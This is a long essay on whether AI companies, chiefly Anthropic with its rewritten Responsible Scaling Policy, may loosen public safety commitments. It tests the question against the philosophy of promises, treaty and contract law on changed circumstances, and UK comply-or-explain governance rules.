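
Anthropic moved nuclear and radiological risks from its RSP to its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the RSP's promise of ASL-3 protections no longer covers them. Version 3.0 of the RSP does not explain the move. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI handled the same risks better in 2025. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It made these risks a research category and said it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model developed the capability. Mowshowitz, who strongly opposed dropping persuasion, said he could accept this change.

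### A condition for legitimate relocation

A developer should be able to move a risk to a more suitable policy, but an equivalent duty should exist there before the old one lapses. The new duty can take a different form. For a slow harm like political persuasion, the developer could replace a test before release with monitoring afterwards. It would need to state how much covert influence would make it restrict the model, who would decide, and when it would publish the results.

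OpenAI's move did not meet this condition. It announced the change and listed it in its change log, which developers don't always do when they move a risk. But the edition of the Model Spec it cited, from February 2025, and its investigations of misuse were already working alongside the framework, so OpenAI removed one layer of protection without adding any new duty to the others.

A company that removes an old rule before writing its replacement has less reason to make the new one demanding. OpenAI removed its persuasion thresholds in April 2025, and its 2026 framework still has none for manipulation.

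If a company concludes that it no longer needs the duty, it should call the change a removal and defend it with evidence about the risk. In 2025, OpenAI could have argued that persuasive models posed too little danger to justify holding one back, and named the test results that would change its mind.

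## Promises, reliance and who can release a company

A company can have a good reason for loosening a commitment and still wrong the people who relied on it. Someone who promised to help a friend move house is right to cancel that morning if her child is ill, but she still owes the friend a phone call and perhaps help finding someone else. Whether Anthropic owed anything similar in February 2026 depends on what kind of commitment it had made, and to whom.

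### Promises, intentions and resolutions

| Undertaking | Example | Who may change it | What the maker owes others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private resolution | Ana decides to give up drinking in January and tells nobody | Ana | Nothing |
| Statement of intention | Ana mentions to Ben that she plans to drive to Leeds on Friday | Ana | A warning, if she knows Ben is counting on it |
| Promise | Ana assures Ben that she will drive him to Leeds on Friday, and he accepts | Ben, by releasing her | The lift, unless Ben releases her or something more important comes up |

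The first RSP reads mostly like a promise. In it, Anthropic made a "public commitment" meant to "establish clear expectations and accountability". It expected its main ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic also reserved the right to amend the policy, as Karnofsky points out. But it told readers to expect mostly "incremental" amendments, such as adding a level or slightly modifying the tests, and the only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. These predictions didn't limit what Anthropic could change, so the rewrite did not break the amendment rules, but it went against an expectation that Anthropic had encouraged.

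### Expectations created on purpose

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks promises bind because of the expectations they create. Suppose Ana deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something. She knows he wants to be sure of it, she acts in order to assure him, and both of them understand all this. Under Principle F, which Scanlon proposes in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Ana must then do it unless Ben consents to her not doing it or she has a special justification.

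Scanlon also describes weaker duties that apply even without a promise. People should take care not to create false expectations that could cause others significant loss, and if they have created one, they should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning can satisfy the second duty, but it doesn't satisfy Principle F, because Ben wanted a lift and a warning only tells him that he won't get one.

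Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace objected in 2003 that Principle F seems circular. Ben might expect the lift only because it would be wrong of Ana to let him down, yet on Scanlon's account it is wrong only because Ben expects the lift. The same problem arises for pause commitments, since many people expected Anthropic to pause against its own interests because they thought it was bound to. The objection does not apply to the weaker duties, which require a developer to warn people in time for them to change their plans if its revision is to be legitimate. If the developer set out to assure particular people, it also needs their consent or a justification strong enough to proceed without it.

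### Evidence that people relied on the pause

Some of Anthropic's staff did set out to assure people. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger disclosed that he had helped draft the first responsible scaling policy (RSP). He argued that campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy, and that good RSPs were a necessary first step that needed public support.

In 2023, Hubinger said that the conditions for a pause were very clear, in reply to a critic who had complained that Anthropic did not make clear when it "would actually pause". Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange, in which Hubinger also called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger later explained that he meant only the text of the policy. This is possible, because the policy did state conditions, and describing a rule does not guarantee that it will last. But Oliver Habryka points to the word "actually"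 in the complaint, which suggests that the critic was asking what the company would do. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he adds that he and Hubinger once set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would force a pause, and that the market had no exception for Anthropic rewriting the commitments. People often leave exceptions out of such questions by accident, but Habryka's reading is still the more natural one.

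Habryka says he asked Anthropic employees about an earlier assurance that the company would not push forward the state of AI capabilities. They disputed that the company had broken it, and offered the RSP as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalls a similar sequence. According to Mowshowitz, employees gave Bloom the earlier assurance in 2022 as a reason to worry less, and the RSP later replaced it.

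These accounts show that people received assurances. There is less evidence that anyone acted on them:

- **Careers.** A LessWrong commenter called aysja says that many people relied on the pause commitment and made career decisions because of it.
- **Recruitment and policy.** Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, says Anthropic used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety. He says it also used them to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. He thinks they may have helped it raise money, but has not confirmed this.
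- **Strategy.** Habryka says people told him that the United States had to beat China to advanced AI. When he replied that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. Another commenter, who had discussed AI security with funders and think tanks, had never heard anyone mention the RSP.

Habryka also estimates that roughly 60 percent of the talent and funding in AI safety moved to plans built on if-then commitments. Karnofsky disputes this. Even if Habryka is right, most of the people who moved were relying more on a general idea about regulation than on Anthropic's promises.

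The best evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who replied to Ó hÉigeartaigh that the RSP "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though he thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He also conceded that much of the first RSP, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. His account deserves weight because he had good reason to play this down.

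Karnofsky guesses that there is some truth in the complaints, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made plans because of it. He is right that the published accounts lack detail. They describe groups and conversations, and none identifies a person who took or refused a particular job because of the pause commitment. But the people most likely to have relied on it are Anthropic's own staff and investors, who have reasons not to complain in public. Anthropic could ask them, and it would learn more from an anonymous survey of everyone who joined between September 2023 and February 2026 than it can from a forum discussion.

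Some of the loudest critics did not rely on the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, says he never gave it any credence. Habryka had predicted that Anthropic would drop its promise of security against state hackers. On Scanlon's account, Habryka therefore has a weaker claim about that promise than the people he was arguing with, who believed it.

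### Who could have released Anthropic

Ben can release Ana by telling her not to bother. Anthropic made its commitment in public, so it had no single promisee to ask.

Anthropic addressed customers, among others, when it announced its first RSP. It compared the policy to the safety testing that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers do before selling a product, and said that such testing ultimately benefits customers. A customer can give up their own claim to that protection, but not the claim of a stranger whom a misused model might harm.

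Anthropic's employees had the best opportunity to object. Thomas says that many of them could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and that drafts circulated more widely for at least three months before the change. But staff who do not object have not necessarily agreed, and those who own shares have the same conflict of interest as investors, because they gain if the company can release models sooner.

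The board approved the rewrite, but it acts for Anthropic, and a company cannot release itself from its own promise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to representing the public, but Anthropic only has to consult it about changes. Governments can speak for their citizens on many matters, and in its 2023 policy Anthropic expected to consult them before loosening its commitments in an emergency, but none of these bodies speaks for everyone a catastrophe could harm.

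A developer could partly solve this problem by naming, in advance, a body that must consent before any commitment is loosened. Anthropic could give the Trust that power. The Trust would be an imperfect stand-in, and Mowshowitz sees little reason to have much confidence in it, given its composition and Anthropic's past actions. But someone other than the promisor could at least refuse a change.

### Revision without a release

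In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered promises to people who cannot release the promiser, such as those who have died or are out of reach, when keeping the promise might go against what both sides would have wanted. He thought people agree that a promise binds only under certain conditions, including that keeping it will not harm the promisee and that circumstances have not materially changed.

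Sidgwick thought everyone would agree that a promisee ought to release the promisor if keeping the promise would now have very different effects from those the parties foresaw. People disagree about what follows if the promisee refuses. Some think every promise tacitly holds only while circumstances stay much the same. Sidgwick warned that this makes the duty to keep promises much less definite. His discussion suggests that a developer that loosens a commitment without being released from it should be able to point to a material change it did not foresee when it made the commitment.

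Politics is Anthropic's best candidate for a change it didn't foresee. Karnofsky recalls that the first RSP appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, a few months after prominent researchers had begun to warn of catastrophe and shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. Anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected much more regulation by 2026. But Karnofsky also says the disappointment had been clear for some time before the rewrite, which raises the question of why Anthropic didn't tell the public sooner. Competition is a weaker candidate, because Anthropic had already considered reckless rivals in 2023.

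Anthropic can also appeal to Sidgwick's condition about harm. It argued that pausing alone would make the world less safe. If that is right, keeping the promise would hurt the public it was meant to protect, which would be a strong justification for loosening it. But many of the people concerned do not accept the premise, and Anthropic decided the question for them.

Richard Holton's work on willpower addresses another side of the problem, one that would exist even if nobody outside had relied on the policy. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he treats a resolution as an intention people form to withstand temptations they expect to feel later. Someone who has resolved to run every morning should reconsider after breaking an ankle, because running no longer serves its purpose, but not because the bed is warm, since the resolution was meant for mornings like that. Holton also thinks people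 should avoid reconsidering when their judgement is likely to be worse than it was when they resolved. Likewise, a developer should not revise a commitment because of the pressure it was meant to withstand.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the rewrite partly by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Mowshowitz quotes him. Competition was the main temptation that a pause commitment had to withstand, so this sounds like giving in to it. Kaplan would presumably reply that the commitment no longer served its purpose, because a pause that only hands the lead to careless rivals doesn't make anyone safer. Both could be true. But Anthropic had faced this question in 2023, when it had less to lose, and had allowed for only a narrow exception. Its later answer deserves suspicion because it was more convenient and was reached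 under more pressure. However, by 2026 its leaders knew far more about AI models than they had when they made the commitment, so their judgement may have improved in some ways.

### What a justified breach leaves owing

Mowshowitz and Habryka think a company can be right to abandon an unworkable promise and still have to answer for doing so. One observer said that critics of the RSP rewrite talk about duties while its defenders talk about consequences, and Habryka replied that both are right. He thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models and campaign for a pause, but he also thinks that stopping because of the RSP would have looked like self-sabotage.

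W. D. Ross defended a similar view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise in order to help someone in distress should feel some compunction, though not shame or repentance, and has a duty to make it up to the promisee. Thomas describes something close to compunction when he writes of "mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first RSP, even though he considers version 3.0 an improvement.

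Karnofsky worries that treating every loosening as dishonourable makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. That is a good objection to permanent blame, but a much weaker objection to an obligation that the company could meet through notice, admission and repair.

**Notice.** Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy before it had to break the old one, and some outsiders commented privately on previews, according to Karnofsky. But the wider public learned of the change only on the day it took effect. A month's notice would have given job candidates and investors time to reconsider. The lack of notice probably did them little harm, because no pause was due, but it would matter more if a company changed its policy just before a release. The current policy still allows Anthropic to publish a change on the day it takes effect.

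Anthropic could have said plainly that it had led people to expect a pause, that it was withdrawing the commitment, and that some of those people had reason to feel let down. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and Thomas went further, but both were giving their own views. Kaplan said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Robert Long, a philosopher, suggests that anyone who called the policy a commitment should have fought the change or should now take responsibility for the decision to break it.

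**Repair.** What a company should do after loosening a commitment depends on what people lost. A critic whom employees ridiculed for doubting the commitment could reasonably expect a retraction. Employees who joined because of the pause could expect to leave on fair terms and to speak freely about why. Anthropic's policy already rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns. The public lost a protection, so it could expect another of similar strength. The Risk Reports replace some of the lost information, but they don't require the company to stop.

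Anthropic can also avoid creating the same expectation again. Soon after the rewrite, Kaplan said the company was "committed" to doing at least as well as its rivals if all of them were transparently careful, and Thomas used the same word for its new reporting rules. Habryka and Mowshowitz objected that the accurate word was now "intending". A reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested "Anthropic's policy is to", which conveys more than an intention without implying that the policy can't change. That wording would suit most of what safety frameworks contain. A developer that wants to keep using "commit" could state beside each commitment who outside the company must agree to any change.

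## Changed circumstances in treaty and contract law

Sidgwick thought most people would say that a promise binds only if circumstances have not materially changed. Courts have had to decide what that means in real disputes, and they only rarely excuse people or states from binding promises because the facts have changed. The conditions they set for doing so are a useful check on a developer that loosens a commitment because circumstances differ from what it expected.

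### The rules for treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969, deals with changed facts in two articles. Under Article 62, a state may end or leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if all of the following are true:

- The change affects circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty.
- The parties did not foresee the change.
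- Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain.

Even then, a state cannot rely on the change if the treaty establishes a boundary, or if the state caused the change by breaching the treaty or another international obligation it owes to a fellow party. A state that meets the conditions may suspend the treaty instead of ending it.

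Article 61 covers impossibility. A state may end a treaty if something indispensable for carrying it out has permanently disappeared, as when two states have agreed to share a river and the river dries up. If the impossibility is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty, and again it cannot rely on an impossibility caused by its own breach. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997) recounts that the states negotiating the article considered and rejected extending it to a country that cannot make payments because of serious financial difficulties. They accepted that such a country might not be to blame for failing to pay, but they did not want its difficulties to end the treaty.

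### Iceland's fishing limits

In 1958 Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 12 nautical miles from its coast, and Britain sent the Royal Navy to oppose it. In a 1961 settlement, Britain recognised the 12-mile zone and agreed to phase out its fishing there over three years. Iceland agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension, and either country could take a dispute about an extension to the International Court of Justice. When Iceland moved to extend its zone to 50 miles, Britain went to the court.

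*Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), a judgment of the International Court of Justice, concerns only whether the court could hear the dispute. Iceland refused to appear, so the judges pieced its case together from letters and official statements.

Iceland mainly argued that fishing fleets could catch far more than in 1961, which threatened the stocks it depended on. Britain disputed this, and the judges did not need to decide who was right. They said that more intensive fishing might help to show that Iceland was entitled to a wider fishing zone, but that it did not affect the promise to let a court decide the matter. To excuse Iceland, the change would have had to turn that promise into "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The promise was the same as in 1961, and the two countries had expected exactly this kind of dispute.

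Iceland also argued that it had got little in return for accepting the court's jurisdiction. Britain had recognised its 12-mile zone in exchange, but by 1971 so many countries claimed 12 miles that the recognition was worth much less. Iceland's prime minister thought the country would probably not have made the agreement had it known how the law would develop. The judges replied that the agreement was also meant to settle later claims, and that this purpose remained. They added that Iceland had already benefited from ten years of British recognition and could not keep that benefit while dropping its side of the agreement. They found by fourteen votes to one that they could hear the case.

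Britain had wanted the judges to go further and say that no state can declare itself released. It argued that changed circumstances only allow a state to ask for release, and that a third party must decide if the other side disagrees. The judges did not need a general rule, because the 1961 agreement already sent such disputes to them.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to jointly build and run a system of dams and locks on the Danube to generate power, control floods and improve navigation. Hungary came to fear serious environmental damage and stopped most of its share of the work. Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its part and designed a substitute, called Variant C, that it could operate alone from its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May. In October, Czechoslovakia diverted between 80 and 90 percent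 of the river's water, returning it to the main channel downstream.

Hungary gave the court five reasons why it had been entitled to end the treaty, and lost on all of them.

| Hungary's argument | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Necessity: the environmental danger left it no choice | Necessity can excuse a state for not performing while the danger lasts, but the treaty survives and the duty revives afterwards |
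| Impossibility: a joint investment that was safe for the environment no longer existed | The treaty let the parties readjust the project, and joint operation had broken down originally because Hungary stopped work |
| Changed circumstances: communism had collapsed, the project was less profitable, and environmental knowledge had advanced | Politics was not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, profits had not fallen far enough, and new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen |
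| Breach: Czechoslovakia had built Variant C | Building it was lawful, and Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river five months after Hungary's notice |
| New environmental law | The parties could have applied it through the treaty |

Several of these answers rely on Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the 1977 treaty, which required the two states to protect water quality, nature and fishing throughout the project, using methods they would agree as they went along. These flexible terms counted against Hungary, although it might have expected them to help by showing that both sides took the environment seriously. They showed that the parties expected the project to need changes, so Hungary could hardly call that need unforeseen. The articles also allowed Hungary to negotiate a different way of carrying out the treaty, a milder remedy than ending it.

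The International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully in diverting the Danube and that both states had failed to comply with the treaty. But it refused to treat these failures as ending the treaty, warning that otherwise states could escape expensive agreements by pointing to each other's failures. It also noted that Hungary had given only six days' notice, although the law of treaties requires states to consult each other in good faith before one withdraws.

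### Fires, coronations and labour shortages

English contract law used to require a person who made an unconditional promise to perform it or pay damages, whatever happened. *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863) created an exception. Caldwell had agreed to let Taylor use a music hall in the Surrey Gardens for four days of concerts, but the hall burned down before the first one. The contract did not mention fire. The court held that both sides must have known from the start that the concerts could not happen without the hall, so it read into the contract an unstated condition excusing performance if the hall perished "without default of the contractor". Taylor could not recover the money he had spent on preparations.

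Forty years later, the courts applied the idea to a case in which nothing had been destroyed. Henry had rented a flat on Pall Mall for two days in June 1902 to watch Edward VII's coronation processions. The king fell ill, the processions were postponed, and Henry refused to pay the remaining £50. The letters that made up the contract, reproduced in the commercial law database Trans-Lex, gave him the rooms "during the days (but not the nights)" and did not mention the coronation. But he had taken the flat after seeing a notice in its window advertising a view of the processions, so both sides knew what he was paying for. The Court of Appeal decided in *Krell v Henry* (1903) that he did not have to pay, because the reason for renting the rooms was gone even though the rooms were still available.

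Changed circumstances can end a contract under the doctrine of frustration, but judges have kept the doctrine narrow. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban DC* (1956), a builder had agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months. Through nobody's fault, there were too few workers after the war, and the job took 22 months. The builder argued that the contract was frustrated so that it could claim the value of the work instead of the agreed price. The House of Lords rejected the argument. Lord Radcliffe said that a contract is frustrated only when new circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different" from what the parties had agreed, so that a party could say, "It was not this that I promised to do." Building the houses had cost more than the builder expected, but it was still the work the builder had promised to do.

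American law has a similar rule for the sale of goods. Under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, a seller who fails to deliver is not in breach if an event has made delivery impracticable and the contract rested on a basic assumption that the event would not happen. Impracticability is easier to show than impossibility, but under the official commentary higher costs alone are not enough, and a rise in the market is a risk that a fixed price is meant to cover. The seller must warn its customers promptly and fairly divide among them any goods it can still deliver.

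### Hardship and the duty to renegotiate

A court that finds a contract frustrated ends it, which is often not what either side wants. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on harmonising private law, publishes principles for international contracts that take a more flexible approach. Under the hardship section of UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6*, a party must perform even if it suffers heavy losses, unless events fundamentally upset the balance of the contract and the party learned of them only after signing, could not reasonably have taken them into account, did not control them and had not accepted the risk.

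| What happens | Is it hardship? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel prices rise after a political crisis, and a carrier asks for 5 percent more | No | The carrier bears the risk of higher costs |
| War breaks out near a region that was already tense, and the price of oil soars | No | The oil supplier could have foreseen it |
| A currency that had been slipping slowly suddenly loses about 80 percent of its value | Normally yes | The slide was foreseeable, but not such a sharp acceleration |
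| War breaks out in three countries at once, and a company that insures ships against war wants higher premiums | No | The insurer had accepted that risk |
| Halfway through a four-year contract, the government makes waste storage ten times as expensive | Yes, for the last two years | Hardship affects only what a party still has to do |

A party in hardship can ask to renegotiate. It must ask promptly, give its grounds, and honestly believe that it is in hardship rather than use the request as a tactic. Asking does not entitle it to stop performing. If the talks fail, either side can go to court, and the judge may end the contract, adapt it or leave it as it is.

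A party cannot demand renegotiation over an event if the contract already adjusts for it. A builder whose price rises automatically with the cost of materials has to accept that formula when materials become more expensive. But if new safety rules raise costs that the formula does not cover, the builder can ask for new terms. A clause that provides for a change makes it harder to use that change as an excuse, as it did for Hungary.

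What a party could have foreseen depends on when it signed. In a note on the pandemic, UNIDROIT (2020) imagines a contract signed on 20 March 2020 in a country with a few cases of COVID-19, whose government has said it does not intend to impose a lockdown. The government imposes one a few days later. UNIDROIT leaves open whether the lockdown was foreseeable, which is fair, because it is hard to say what people should have expected from a government.

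### When only one side can change the promise

All these rules apply to promises that bind until something excuses them, but a developer can amend its safety framework. Lawyers call the extreme version of this an illusory promise. The legal scholar Arthur Corbin's treatise gives the example of someone who promises to do something "if I want to when the time arrives". That person has promised nothing, and a court will not enforce the statement. Habryka makes much the same complaint about Anthropic's pause commitment.

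But a power to withdraw does not always make a promise illusory. The leading California case concerns a policy that a company wrote by itself, so it is closer to a safety framework than any treaty is. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other positions if it eliminated their jobs, and that it would keep this policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. In January 1990 it warned them that it might end the policy. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end on 1 April 1992, and offered better pensions to managers who stayed and severance pay to those who left. Sixty former managers sued, but most had signed away their claims, which left eight in the case.

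Pacific Bell did not try to prove that its business plan was in trouble, but argued that it could end the policy anyway. The California Supreme Court agreed by four votes to three in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). The majority held that an employer can end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice and without taking away benefits that employees have already earned, such as pensions. It did not count job security as such a benefit. It also found that the policy was never illusory, because Pacific Bell had to obey it for as long as it was in force. A federal appeals court then applied this ruling in the federal case of the same name and decided for the company.

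The majority reached this result by deciding that nobody could measure whether the business plan had been materially affected, so the policy had no definite end. Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, thought this was plainly wrong. Pacific Bell had told its managers that the phrase meant a serious financial situation, not an "easy out" for the company, and it had never claimed to be in one. George objected that an employer could now offer job security to keep workers when they were scarce, then withdraw it in a downturn, when they needed it.

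His reading of what Pacific Bell promised is more convincing. The majority's rule is still useful for promises that really have no stated end, because it gives people time to react. Courts in some other states require more. Arizona's supreme court requires employees to agree to the change, partly because an employer could otherwise cancel a job-security policy and dismiss people on the same day.

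### Whether the law would have excused Anthropic

Nobody could have taken Anthropic's pause commitment to the International Court of Justice, and probably nobody could have enforced it elsewhere. But suppose it had been binding, and Anthropic had asked a judge in February 2026 to release the company from it because circumstances had changed.

**Was the change unforeseen?** The two main outside changes Anthropic cited were competition and the lack of government action. It had foreseen the competition, since its first policy already included an emergency exception in case rivals acted recklessly. Anthropic therefore resembles the oil supplier in UNIDROIT's example that signed a fixed-price contract in a tense region. It might say it is more like the party with the collapsing currency, because the race was under way in 2023 but then sped up dramatically. That could be right, but Anthropic would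 have to show that competition in 2026 was far more intense than it had reason to expect, and its announcement did not try to show this.

Anthropic has a better case on politics, because a company could reasonably have failed to predict the turn away from regulation. Under Article 62, though, the expectation of regulation must also have been an essential basis of the commitment. Anthropic's argument is stronger than Hungary's here, because Hungary's dams would have produced the same electricity under any political system, whereas a pause by one company works much less well without rules for the others. Government action therefore mattered directly to what Anthropic was trying to achieve, but the people it was addressing had no clear reason to know this. Henry did not have to pay his rent because both sides understood that he was paying to see the processions. Readers of the 2023 policy saw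 a commitment to pause, and its one substantial exception did not depend on whether governments had acted.

**Did Anthropic cause the problem?** The treaty rule bars a state from relying on changed circumstances only if its own breach led to the change. Anthropic broke no commitment in its policy by competing, so that rule would not stop it. Contract law is stricter. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company had hired a trawler that needed a fishing licence. It applied for licences for five boats, received three, and gave them all to other boats, then claimed that the hire contract was frustrated. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, rejected this because the company had chosen which boats got licences. Anthropic did not control Congress or its rivals, but it did choose how to divide its staff and money between security and building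 more capable models. That choice would weaken a plea that it could not have the safeguards ready in time, but not a plea that pausing had become pointless, which depends on what others do.

On the reasoning in the Icelandic case, the change was not fundamental, because Anthropic's obligation had not been transformed. If the safeguards weren't ready in 2026, its policy required it to stop, as it had in 2023, and late safeguards were the situation the obligation was written for. The higher cost would not change this. The Fareham builder lost despite needing nearly three times as long as planned, and Anthropic had told the public that it would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

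Anthropic could still argue that a pause of several years is radically different from one of a few months. This is its best argument on this element. Although the policy set no maximum length, a judge might accept the argument if Anthropic could show that everyone in 2023 had a short pause in mind.

A judge would also ask whether the change had happened yet. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Hungary lost one of its arguments because it acted on a breach that it foresaw but that had not yet occurred. Under the law, a party that sees trouble coming should say so, but keep performing until the trouble arrives or the other side agrees to new terms.

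**Was the relief proportionate?** Anthropic's strongest reason for dropping the pause commitment was that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Hardship and frustration have little to do with this, since they mostly concern burdens on the person who made the promise. The nearest legal idea is Hungary's plea of necessity. Even if Hungary had proved necessity, the treaty would only have been suspended until the danger passed. By analogy, Anthropic could have suspended the pause commitment while careless rivals were close behind, and been bound again once they were not.

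The promises to delay in version 3.0's appendix partly resemble this, but they shift the burden of proof, because they apply only when there is good evidence that the emergency does not exist. If Anthropic had to rely on necessity as an excuse, it would have to show that the emergency existed.

Anthropic's competitor clause was also something like Articles 15, 19 and 20 of Hungary's treaty. A judge would ask why Anthropic did not wait and use that clause, just as UNIDROIT would hold a builder to a price formula that covers the cost of materials. Government inaction would have been a proper subject for renegotiation, like the new safety rules in UNIDROIT's example, because the clause did not cover it.

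Under these tests, Anthropic would probably have lost if it had cited competition as the changed circumstance. It would have had a respectable case if it had cited politics, but mainly for new terms or a suspension.

### The easier test for a company policy

Anthropic does much better under the rule in *Asmus*, which does not require an employer to have any particular reason.

| What the California court looked at | Pacific Bell | Anthropic |
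|---|---|---|
| Time in force | About six years | About two and a half years |
| Notice | A general warning in 1990, then more than five months' formal notice | None to the public, though many staff could follow early discussion for about a year |
| Benefits already earned | Untouched, and the company offered better pensions | None that resemble a pension |
| What the company had said about ending the policy | It would last until a serious change in the business | The company could amend it |

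Two and a half years is probably a reasonable time in an industry that changes this quickly, and Anthropic had reserved a right to amend its policy, a right that Pacific Bell's policy did not spell out. Anthropic's case is weaker on notice, because its policy was also addressed to people outside the company.

A notice period helps make a policy binding. The California judges said that a policy is a real promise if the company must obey it until it has properly withdrawn it. A company that can withdraw a policy overnight has to obey it only when it wants to, which is close to Corbin's example of an illusory promise. Suppose a developer has a model ready in May without the safeguards it promised. It can release the model that month if it can amend its policy at once, but if a loosening takes effect only after six months, it must hold the model back until November or finish the safeguards sooner.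 The developer remains free to revise its policy, but it can't use a revision to avoid the delay it now faces. Iceland also promised Britain six months' notice, and the court assumed that both countries thought this would leave enough time to negotiate or, failing that, to bring the matter before the judges.

### Where the comparison breaks down

UNIDROIT can tell a struggling builder to talk to the customer first, because the customer is a party to the contract, knows what the building is worth, and can agree to pay more or wait longer. An AI developer that has made its promise to the public has no equivalent party to renegotiate with.

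Iceland and Hungary both seem to have believed that the facts had changed enough to release them from their agreements, and each had a serious interest at stake. They lost because about fifteen judges who did not share that interest looked at the same facts. Anthropic also had no outside judge, and its board decided for itself whether circumstances had changed enough to release the company from its commitment. The board may still have been right, but its decision carries less weight than a court's ruling would.

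Finally, courts decide whether a change is fundamental by comparing it with the original bargain, and nobody agreed to give Anthropic anything specific in return for its promise to pause. The promise probably helped it recruit, and a court might treat this as the judges treated Iceland's ten years of recognition, as a benefit that makes it harder to withdraw. But no one can say how much pausing Anthropic owed in exchange for that benefit, so a judge would have no original balance to restore.

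Some of these gaps count against the developer. When a court wrongly excuses a builder, the customer loses money but may be able to hire someone else. If a developer wrongly excuses itself from a pause, the harm may fall on strangers and may be impossible to repair with money. That is a reason to require at least as much evidence of changed circumstances as contract law does. But courts can be strict with businesses partly because a business that finds a contract unbearable can usually break it and pay damages. A developer that believes a pause would be dangerous doesn't have that option, and a rule that never let it revise would force it to choose between openly breaking its commitment and doing something it thinks is harmful.

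## Comply-or-explain rules

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company either follows each provision of a code of good practice or publishes its reasons for not doing so. Shareholders then judge whether the reasons are good enough. Nobody has to approve a departure in advance, whereas a court can refuse a plea of changed circumstances. British companies have worked this way for more than thirty years, and researchers have studied how well they explain their departures.

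### From the Cadbury Report to the current UK code

In 1992 a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury proposed a code of practice for British boards, after several large companies collapsed with little warning in their accounts. The London Stock Exchange then required listed companies to say whether they followed the code and, if not, to explain why. The Combined Code replaced the Cadbury code in 1998 and became the UK Corporate Governance Code in 2010. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a UK regulator, maintains the Code. The current edition, the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), has applied since January 2025.

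Every company must apply the Code's broad principles, but it may depart from the detailed provisions. One provision says a chair should serve for no more than nine years, and another recommends that an outsider help review the board's performance at least every three years. A company may keep its chair for eleven years, but the UK's listing rules require it to disclose this and explain why.

The FRC's *UK responds to European Commission's Recommendation* argues that this flexibility allows more demanding standards than hard rules could. A hard rule has to be tolerable for every company it covers, while a default only has to suit most of them. Karnofsky's case for revisable safety frameworks is similar.

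### What an explanation should contain

The Code sets out what the FRC expects of an explanation, and the FRC's separate guidance, which the legal news site Mondaq summarises, adds some detail. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014) lists what the EU expects.

| Subject | UK regulator | EU recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The departure | Which provision, and the background | In what manner the company has departed |
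| The reasons | A clear and convincing rationale | The reasons for departing |
| The decision | Not listed | How the company reached the decision |
| The effects | The impact, any added risks and the steps taken to reduce them | Any substitute measure, and how it serves the same aim |
| The duration | When the company expects to comply, if the departure is temporary | The same |

An explanation can meet most of these requirements and still offer little assurance. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives a model explanation from a company that had postponed an outside review of its board. The review was due in 2021, but each year the company judged that it would be of limited benefit because the board had changed so much. The company ran internal reviews instead, with a survey by a third party, and said it would decide during 2025 how to conduct that year's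 review. The explanation is specific and covers the substitute measure, but the outside review was four years late and the company had not promised a date for it.

### How well companies explain themselves

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud's *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010) examined 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. It found that compliance rose over the period, but that companies often gave standard explanations when they did not comply. An earlier version of the study, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions and found that average compliance with a provision rose from 77 percent to 91 percent.

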